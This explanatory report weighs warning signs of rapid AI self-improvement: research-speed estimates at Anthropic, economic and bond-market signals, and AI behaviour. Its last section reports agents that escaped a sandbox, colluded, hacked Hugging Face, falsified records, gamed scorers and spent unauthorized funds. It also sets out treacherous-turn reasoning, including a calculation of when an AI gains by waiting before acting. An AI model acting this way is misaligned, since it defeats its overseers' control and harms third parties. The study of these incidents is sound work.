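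A fall in one kind of computing can also be misleading. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Anyone who could see only the total would have seen little change.

### The jump in spring 2026

Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to interpret these measures as events unfold. Anthropic's researchers were using the model by March 2026, and the company announced it in April. It belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, previously the company's largest class.

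Mythos Preview did extremely well on tests of research skills. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still working correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five main insights. According to an online digest titled *METR*, Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test the same ideas. But METR also found that Mythos Preview judged ideas badly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions.

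Progress on Anthropic's index sped up sharply. The slope after the change was 1.86 or 4.28 times the slope before it, depending on where the analyst split the line. For example, suppose a model's score rises by one point a month for a year and then by six points in two months. If the line is split at the end of the year, the pace triples. Splitting it four months earlier gives a rise of ten points over the last six months, so the pace increases by only two-thirds.

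The faster progress had at least three possible explanations. The larger model might have given a single boost, after which progress would return to its old pace. AI might have started to speed up research, and the faster pace would continue. Or Anthropic might have tuned the model to its own tests, so that the index exaggerated the gain. In April nobody could use the index to tell the first two apart, because a single step and a lasting acceleration look the same until several more models have come out.

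More models came out over the summer and autumn, and Anthropic let METR see scores for some that it hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased ones don't, because their scores kept rising at the faster pace. The commentator dprkay replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a moderately steeper slope, fitted quite well.

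| Estimate of Anthropic's progress | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| At the release of Mythos Preview, by one choice of break | 1.86 |
| At the release of Mythos Preview, by another choice of break | 4.28 |
| Anthropic's own estimate shortly before METR's | about 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, adding models from all other developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, treating Mythos as a separate jump | 1.63 |

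The highest estimate now seems to result from having very few data points. The idea of a single step also looks wrong, but the new pace is still uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for its own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

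Finding out what had happened in April took about half a year and access to secret data. If the jump had been the start of a very fast takeoff, the answer would have come too late.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that they automate research dangerously fast, and invites METR to check the reports. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report failed to support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and offered too few answers, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because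 of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

METR's review didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers had been using since at least March. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

The report for August put Anthropic closer to its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic conceded in it that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures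 from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it by now (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In a document for investors, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

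This is the kind of alarm that Grace recommended, with a measurable threshold chosen in advance. But it is difficult to use when the threshold is two and METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of either 1.3 or 3. With that much uncertainty, a company can report for months that it is below its threshold by choosing the lower of two reasonable estimates, without being dishonest. A policy that took effect once the threshold was plausibly crossed, rather than probably crossed, would make this harder.

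METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up research at any company. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the faster progress. It also heard that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although some researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

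Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any view on it.

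METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on Anthropic for access and says it could lose that access if it criticises the redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. But METR's result is more believable if, as Mowshowitz reports, its team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

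The estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, mostly ones with clear answers. Readers could easily miss this limit, because AP (2026) reported on the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a claim about everything the systems can do.

### Whether more code means faster research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code to try to estimate how much research has sped up. Kwa (2026), which gives a personal opinion and not METR's, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic can get done.

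Suppose that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and that the other work used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding became instant, researchers could only double their output, so they could use at most twice as much code. They are producing eight times as much, so either research is more flexible than that or much of the code is of little use. A common formula for the flexible case multiplies the square roots of the two inputs. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

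The answer depends on how much of the value of research comes from coding. If the share is a quarter instead of half, the same formula gives 8^0.25, or only about 1.7. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that AI doesn't use more lines to do the same job. One reader of the online version of Kwa's article replied that coding agents let people test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they found good ones about as often as before. If research is like this, a company can write eight times as much code and learn only slightly more from it.

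Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from faster progress to faster researchers. AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to provide half the growth and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If algorithms provided two-thirds of the growth, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, researchers' speed must rise by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, so tripling the pace would require them to work nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries are running out sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelve.

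The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If algorithms used to provide half the growth, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by a factor of anywhere from under 3 to 25, before any allowance for harder problems. The true figure could be close to Kwa's estimate or many times higher.

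Both calculations depend on whether a shortage of good judgement will limit progress. Anthropic accepts that choosing problems and knowing which results to trust are still human strengths. Like Patel, it thinks patient trial and error matters more, since great new ideas in AI come years apart.

Anthropic has suggestive but limited evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whose idea was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Newer models did better than older ones on the same problems, but these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than people, because the researcher had made a mistake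 in every case.

In another experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Problems with a clear score suit AI unusually well, so the result is probably better evidence of how fast AI can search for answers than of whether it can choose worthwhile questions.

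### What outsiders cannot see

Only unreleased models showed that progress had stayed fast after Mythos Preview, so anyone who relied on released models would have misjudged the most important development of 2026. Even a short delay between internal use and release can matter. On METR's graph, two of the unreleased models share a date with public models and score about 1.6 points higher, which dprkay estimates is only about three weeks of progress at the current pace. But that much progress would have taken nearly six weeks at the earlier pace, and if progress sped up further, the same delay would hide a larger difference in ability.

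AI companies also run their models with more computing power than members of the public use. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that they use something like 10,000 times as much. A company could therefore get results from a model that outsiders never would, even if it released every model on the day training finished.

The law gives the public little information about AI models that companies use only internally. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries. Developers have to publish a report on a model only when they make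 it available to others, so a company can use a model for its own research indefinitely without publishing one.

The California law doesn't require companies to reveal how much of their research AI does, how much faster the research is going, or how far their best internal model is ahead of their best public one. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and says it will keep publishing figures even without such a requirement. For now, companies choose which figures to publish and when, so a company that noticed signs of a jump could stop publishing the figures that showed them when outsiders most needed to know.

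## Signs in the economy and financial markets

AI companies can stop publishing figures about their own research, but they can't hide economic growth, employment or bond prices. If growth sped up for years before a decisive jump, even people who don't follow AI risk would notice. Christiano expects roughly this pattern, but Yudkowsky doesn't.

### How much warning a four-year doubling gives

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He uses output because he thinks it is a good guide to AI's other effects, including military ones.

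The test gives less warning than it seems to. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. In the table, human output grows by 3% a year, and both outputs reach 100 in year 0.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 90 | 4% |
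| −3 | 3.7 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years to year 0 and then doubles again in one year, so Christiano's prediction comes true. But three years before AI matches human output, growth is only 6%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. The acceleration becomes unmistakable a year later, although statisticians publish each year's figure only after that year ends.

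If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the prediction would fail. The first one-year doubling of total output would start about eleven months before year 0, when total output had grown by only a quarter over the previous four years. The test therefore depends mostly on how fast AI output is growing when it becomes a large part of the economy. Historical evidence is limited. AI Impacts looked for earlier cases in which total output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and its candidates include the years between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, for which any figure is a guess.

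### Why growth might come first

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that if someone will pay for an AI that could take over the world, someone else would have paid half as much six months earlier for one that merely transformed it, because even six months of such an AI would be extremely profitable (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

He also thinks big leaps happen mainly where few people have been trying. He estimates that DeepMind's AlphaZero put computer Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend, but hardly anyone had spent much on Go before DeepMind. Once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, they have already found the easy improvements, so it is hard for one of them to get far ahead.

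Christiano therefore expects AI to become useful in one industry after another. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he guessed that by the time AI took over the work of improving AI, making and developing hardware and software would account for 10% to 20% of world output. Much of the early growth would come from factories, chips, robots, solar panels and mining equipment.

### Why growth might stay on trend

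Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until transformative AI arrives because he thinks the economy can't absorb much of what a moderately clever AI could offer. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes to testing and approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is nearly worthless unless somebody builds a city to suit it.

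World output is also the sum of a huge number of products, most of which go through several stages of production, so a dramatic improvement in one stage barely changes the total.

None of this would slow down an AI that didn't need customers. An AI that could build its own machines without permission would start "its own economy", in Yudkowsky's words, and its activity wouldn't appear in growth figures beforehand. Its predecessor might have nearly all the same technology and still be unable to do this, just as a nuclear reactor slightly too small for a chain reaction produces hardly any power.

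Cotra objected that AI can be very valuable in places where no regulator or customer has to approve it, such as chip design, shipping and running data centres. This looks right so far, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which didn't need a licence to use it that way. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if the production of computing power started at 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, it would look to him like part of a takeoff, even though total output would have risen by less than 10%. On either view, it makes sense to track the industries that supply AI research separately from the economy as a whole.

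If AI becomes superhuman next year and transforms the economy soon afterwards, there won't have been time for the gradual stage that Christiano predicted. Suppose world output has grown by 3% a year since the start of 2024. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027 alone. Christiano acknowledged this possibility in 2021, when he said that his prediction would have been wrong if extreme changes came as early as 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

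### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost any measure Yudkowsky chose, including test scores, wages, the value of coding models and the size of various industries. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because for the next few years he would extend the same trend lines as Christiano. He expected some trends to break sharply upwards but couldn't say which. He considered buying a kind of insurance against a collection of trends breaking, but they never agreed on which trends to include or what it should cost. The forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad were a rare case where their numbers clearly differed.

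Yudkowsky could win a bet on economic growth only when everyone died, but he agreed that if AI made world output grow by 10% in a year, this would be evidence for Christiano's view.

They also named other signs that would favour one view or the other. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single project to build human-level AI would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that spending $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Christiano thought $10 trillion was about right for the whole effort, including chip factories and data centres. He said he would start to think Yudkowsky was right if Google ran giant projects to automate its own work without much effect on the outside economy.

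Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which favours Christiano's view, although the money is spread across many projects and pays for plenty of ordinary computing. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, yet there is no sign of a boom in world output, which favours Yudkowsky's view. Neither observation is decisive, because an early stage of the gradual takeoff Christiano expects would also look like this.

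Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet, which shows how little an ordinary year can do to settle their disagreement. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past surprises as victories while declining to say what would happen next. The complaint is fair, since someone who makes the same forecasts as everyone else can't claim a better record. But Yudkowsky could still be right about an eventual jump, and if his forecasts until then match everyone else's, several more years of normal growth would be poor evidence against it.

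### What interest rates should do

Bond prices might be more informative, because investors in long-term bonds have money at stake on what the world will be like decades from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up.

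In the simplest case, economists write this as

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ (sigma) measures how much people dislike having much more to spend in some years than in others, and ρ (rho) is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%.

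The risk of extinction raises interest rates by raising ρ. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect a loan in a year, a lender needs about 11% interest just to compensate for that risk.

Nobody is certain when transformative AI will arrive, so an earlier online version of the argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish uses probabilities. In their model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have raised the 30-year real interest rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have raised it by 6.5 points. The actual rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to the possibility of transformative AI within ten years.

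Some evidence supports both halves of the theory. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates have tended to come before faster growth. The evidence on extinction is necessarily indirect. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They invested less in their future because they expected shorter lives, though a degree is a very different investment from a bond.

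Share prices are harder to interpret. AI that kills everyone is bad for shares, but AI that makes everyone rich could also lower share prices, because it would raise interest rates, and higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

### Why the market might be silent

One objection is that only a few investors know much about AI. In early 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, and a few hundred well-informed people can't move a market of that size by themselves. Chow and colleagues reply that the potential profits are too large for professionals to ignore. They estimate that if long-term rates rose by three percentage points, people who had bet on the rise would make about $1 trillion.

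But those people would have to stay solvent until everyone else agreed with them. Christiano has bet against 30-year government bonds, and someone in his position could lose a lot of money if rates fell before they rose. If AI killed everyone overnight, the bet would never pay off. Chow and colleagues point out that someone who expects this can still gain by borrowing now and spending the money. But few lenders will give an ordinary person a large loan for that purpose, so such borrowing can't do much to correct the price.

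Yudkowsky doubts that investors look ahead this well. He had read about the Chinese property company Evergrande's debt troubles several weeks before share prices around the world dipped over them in September 2021. If investors are slow to react to a company's debts, he sees no reason to expect them to price in AI early and smoothly.

Interest rates might not rise even if investors foresaw transformative AI. People save more when they fear becoming poorer, and AI could make some people rich and others unemployed. Suppose, with the same values of σ and ρ, that everyone is sure of having 5% more to spend next year. The interest rate is then about 6%. If they instead have an even chance of 30% more or 20% less, the average is still 5% more, but the rate falls to about zero because people save more in case they end up with less.

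Economists can build models in which transformative AI raises interest rates or lowers them. In Maresca (2025), beliefs about transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. A later model by the same economist has the opposite result. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

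The effect on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth AI brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI just gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will soon be worth much less to them than it is now, so they have less reason to save. But if it creates things that nobody can buy today, they might want to save as much as possible for when those things arrive. Chow and colleagues accept that in this case the prospect of safe AI wouldn't raise rates, although the prospect of extinction still would.

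Rates could also rise because companies borrow more to invest. The economist Tyler Cowen expects them to borrow heavily to build whatever AI makes worthwhile, and suggests that AI with general human abilities could raise investment by 5% or more of US output. Companies borrow heavily in any investment boom, so a moderate rise in rates would suggest that investors expected AI to be profitable, but not that a jump was close.

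### What bond prices have done

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked at US government bonds around 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, interest rates should have risen. They fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. On a simple economic model, this would mean that a typical release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of either extreme outcome by 0.13 percentage points, or made them more pessimistic about ordinary growth. The model treats extinction and unlimited abundance the same way, because money is useless in both.

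These windows are wide for so many events. Each runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, so 15 windows without overlap would cover most of the two years. Several releases came within weeks of one another, so the average can count the same fall in rates more than once.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, uses only the release days themselves and finds the same pattern. The real rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting five years ahead has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, but it fell by about one point in total over the 43 days with important releases. If the rate moves by around 0.06 points on a typical day, the changes on 43 randomly picked days would usually add up to less than 0.4 points in either direction, so the fall probably isn't just luck.

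The falls are still hard to interpret. A price change on the day of a release shows how the model compared with what investors expected. If they had put the chance of transformative AI at 20% and a slightly disappointing model lowered it to 18%, rates would fall even though 18% is still very high. In the later version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi again interpret the falls as lower expectations of growth, but investors saving more because they worried about their jobs could also have caused them.

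The overall rise of one point is more useful. It is far smaller than the increases of 6.5 and 13 points in the model by Chow and colleagues, so either most investors don't expect transformative AI soon or the model is wrong about how they would behave if they did. The rise doesn't suggest a jump and could come from inflation, government borrowing or an ordinary boom.

### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether we are approaching an economic singularity, a point after which growth speeds up without limit. Chow and colleagues note that he built a model from one particular set of assumptions and checked its predictions against economic data.

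Whether rapid progress in computing raises overall growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace everything else. Suppose computing makes up 10% of all spending and its price halves. If people respond by buying three times as much, spending on it rises by half and its share of the total goes up to about 14%, so the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes more important and raises overall growth. If they buy only one and a half times as much, its share falls below 8%, and growth depends more and more on whatever improves slowly.

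Nordhaus therefore tested whether capital's share of income was rising, whether computers and software were becoming a larger part of all capital, and whether productivity and wages were growing faster. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the past few years are different. The spending test applies to the whole economy, of which AI is still a tiny part. AI alone would pass it, because the cost of a given level of ability has fallen quickly while customers' spending on AI has multiplied. The tests are also designed to detect a gradual change in national statistics, so if Yudkowsky is right, they could stay negative until transformative AI arrives.

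### Revenue, computing prices and jobs

The most striking economic figure of 2026 is the growth in AI companies' revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies except Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

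Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Anthropic's growth did speed up in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue roughly tripled, but Todd doubted that it could find enough computing power to keep that up.

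Revenue is hard to fake and shows that customers find AI useful, but it can't be used to tell an approaching jump from a very successful product. A company close to a jump might even earn less than it could because it is using its best models and most of its chips for its own research. Competition can also keep prices, and therefore revenue, well below what AI is worth to its users.

By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1% of world output. If their revenue keeps growing as fast as the industry's did in 2025, it will reach 1% around the start of 2028. Revenue doesn't include the extra output that AI helps customers produce, but so far this has had little effect on overall growth. AI will probably still not show up clearly in figures for output or productivity in 2027, when several of the forecasters who follow AI most closely expect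 it to match the best human researchers.

Capital spending comes earlier, since companies must build data centres before they can use them. But it shows only what executives and investors hope for. Railway and telephone companies also spent enormous sums in anticipation of demand, and some misjudged when it would come. Spending would be better evidence if it kept rising after companies could no longer count on outside customers to pay for it, because that would suggest they valued the computers mainly for their own research.

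The price of computing power may be a better sign than either. It has historically fallen by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $2 an hour at the time, and Todd estimates that one chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace an office worker, companies would compete for chips until renting one for an hour cost about as much as an hour of that worker's time, or $50. An ordinary shortage could easily explain a 30% rise, and new factories would eventually end it. A 25-fold rise that continued while the supply of chips was growing would be much harder to explain that way.

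Employment is the figure most people would notice, but it could mislead them in both directions. Christiano expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing with only a modest effect on output, so large job losses in one industry needn't mean that a jump is near. Companies also cut jobs because of high interest rates or to pay for data centres. But jobs can also survive until very late. While AI can do most of a task but not all of it, the people who do the rest become more valuable, so the last people AI replaces may be paid more than ever just before it happens. Cotra wondered in 2021 whether good hardware and software researchers might earn $20 million a year at that point.

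## Signs in the behaviour of AI systems

Evidence about whether people are about to lose control of AI has to come mainly from how AI systems behave, especially when finishing a task would require breaking a rule. Economic figures are little help. Researchers gathered a great deal of behavioural evidence in 2026. How much warning it gives depends on whether a dangerous AI would show signs of danger before it could do permanent harm.

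### Why weaker systems might give the danger away

Breaking a rule takes less skill than breaking it without getting caught, and much less than resisting everyone who then tries to intervene. If AI systems become inclined to break rules before they are good at hiding it, people will catch them misbehaving for a while. This would produce warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a larger danger.

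The number of AI systems in use makes people more likely to notice an attempt to escape human control. Suppose companies run agents a million times a day, one run in 100,000 includes a serious attempt, and people notice one attempt in ten. They would catch about one a day. The chance of noticing each attempt would have to fall to about one in 5,000 for there to be an even chance of a year with no discoveries.

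This calculation treats the runs as independent, but many of them use copies of the same model. If that model has a reason to wait, every copy has the same reason, so a million runs may reveal no more than a single run would.

The argument also assumes that somebody is looking for the signs, and that the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Even when both assumptions hold, people might have only a few months to respond if AI went from hiding things badly to hiding them well within one generation of models.

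### Why a capable system might wait

Bostrom described the opposite possibility in *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. An AI too weak to get its way cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. The online post *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for a weak agent to cooperate. It gets more by trading with people than by fighting them, and it may want to seem friendly so that its operators don't shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies once the agent is strong enough.

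Cotra applies this to current training methods in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In her scenario, a company trains a model called Alex to be a creative planner, and Alex comes to understand its training and the psychology of its designers. While people are in control, Alex has an incentive to do whatever they reward, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if they were not in control.

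Whether an AI does better to wait or act now depends on what it expects to happen to it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of achieving its aims if it acts now and a 90% chance if it acts in two years, provided it still exists then with the same aims. If the probability of its surviving with those aims is s, waiting is better when 0.9 × s is greater than 0.05, or when s is above about 6%. An AI that expected its developers to replace it might still wait. If it were almost certain that they would soon change its aims through training, it would do better to act now, even though it would probably fail. Companies that often replace their models may therefore see more attempts that are likely to fail.

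Bostrom pointed out that the AI needn't care about its own survival. It might expect its developers to give the next system similar goals, and might even malfunction deliberately to make them falsely confident about that system. A treacherous turn can also happen without any earlier deception for people to detect. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does so by being useful, until it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

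A deliberate turn requires an AI with long-term aims, a good understanding of its situation and enough self-control that every copy of it behaves well. Some people doubt that today's chatbots are anything like this, and think they are helpful simply because training made them so.

Serious attempts that visibly fail would support the warning-shot argument, especially if models from several companies made them. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of testing would support Bostrom's argument. By 2025, researchers had found that leading models can often detect when they are being tested. Each argument could be right about different systems, and the first AI that tries to fake good behaviour may do it badly.

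### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, all without being told to. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

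For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had thought only one or two agents attacked it.

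Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it and pass. The agents had a general way of cheating within hours, but kept working in case the scorer rejected answers obtained that way. It would not have, so days of further effort didn't improve their results.

Much of this fits a system that misbehaves before it can do so competently. The agents wrote down what they were doing, both in their reasoning and in messages to one another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records, but the only trial runs the investigators found were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

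But it took OpenAI a long time to understand what was happening. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May. One team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

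OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The outside investigators didn't check this estimate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked. They also looked at almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July.

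### Other cases, and how often models cheat

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent got past a government website's restrictions and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In both cases the agent had questioned whether to go ahead. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

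OpenAI didn't discover or disclose most of the 19 cases until months after they happened. If finding a case typically takes three months, a count made in October will miss many that happened after July. Most of the 19 date from May or June, but that may not mean things improved over the summer.

The public may also hear about cases late, or from someone other than the developer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German website that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed this publicly and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

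The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model kept working on a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and went as far as trying to get into the institute's own systems. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes to mean that the details of training matter a lot.

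The security company Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Eastmoney's Chinese news report on the same tests, *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
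| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

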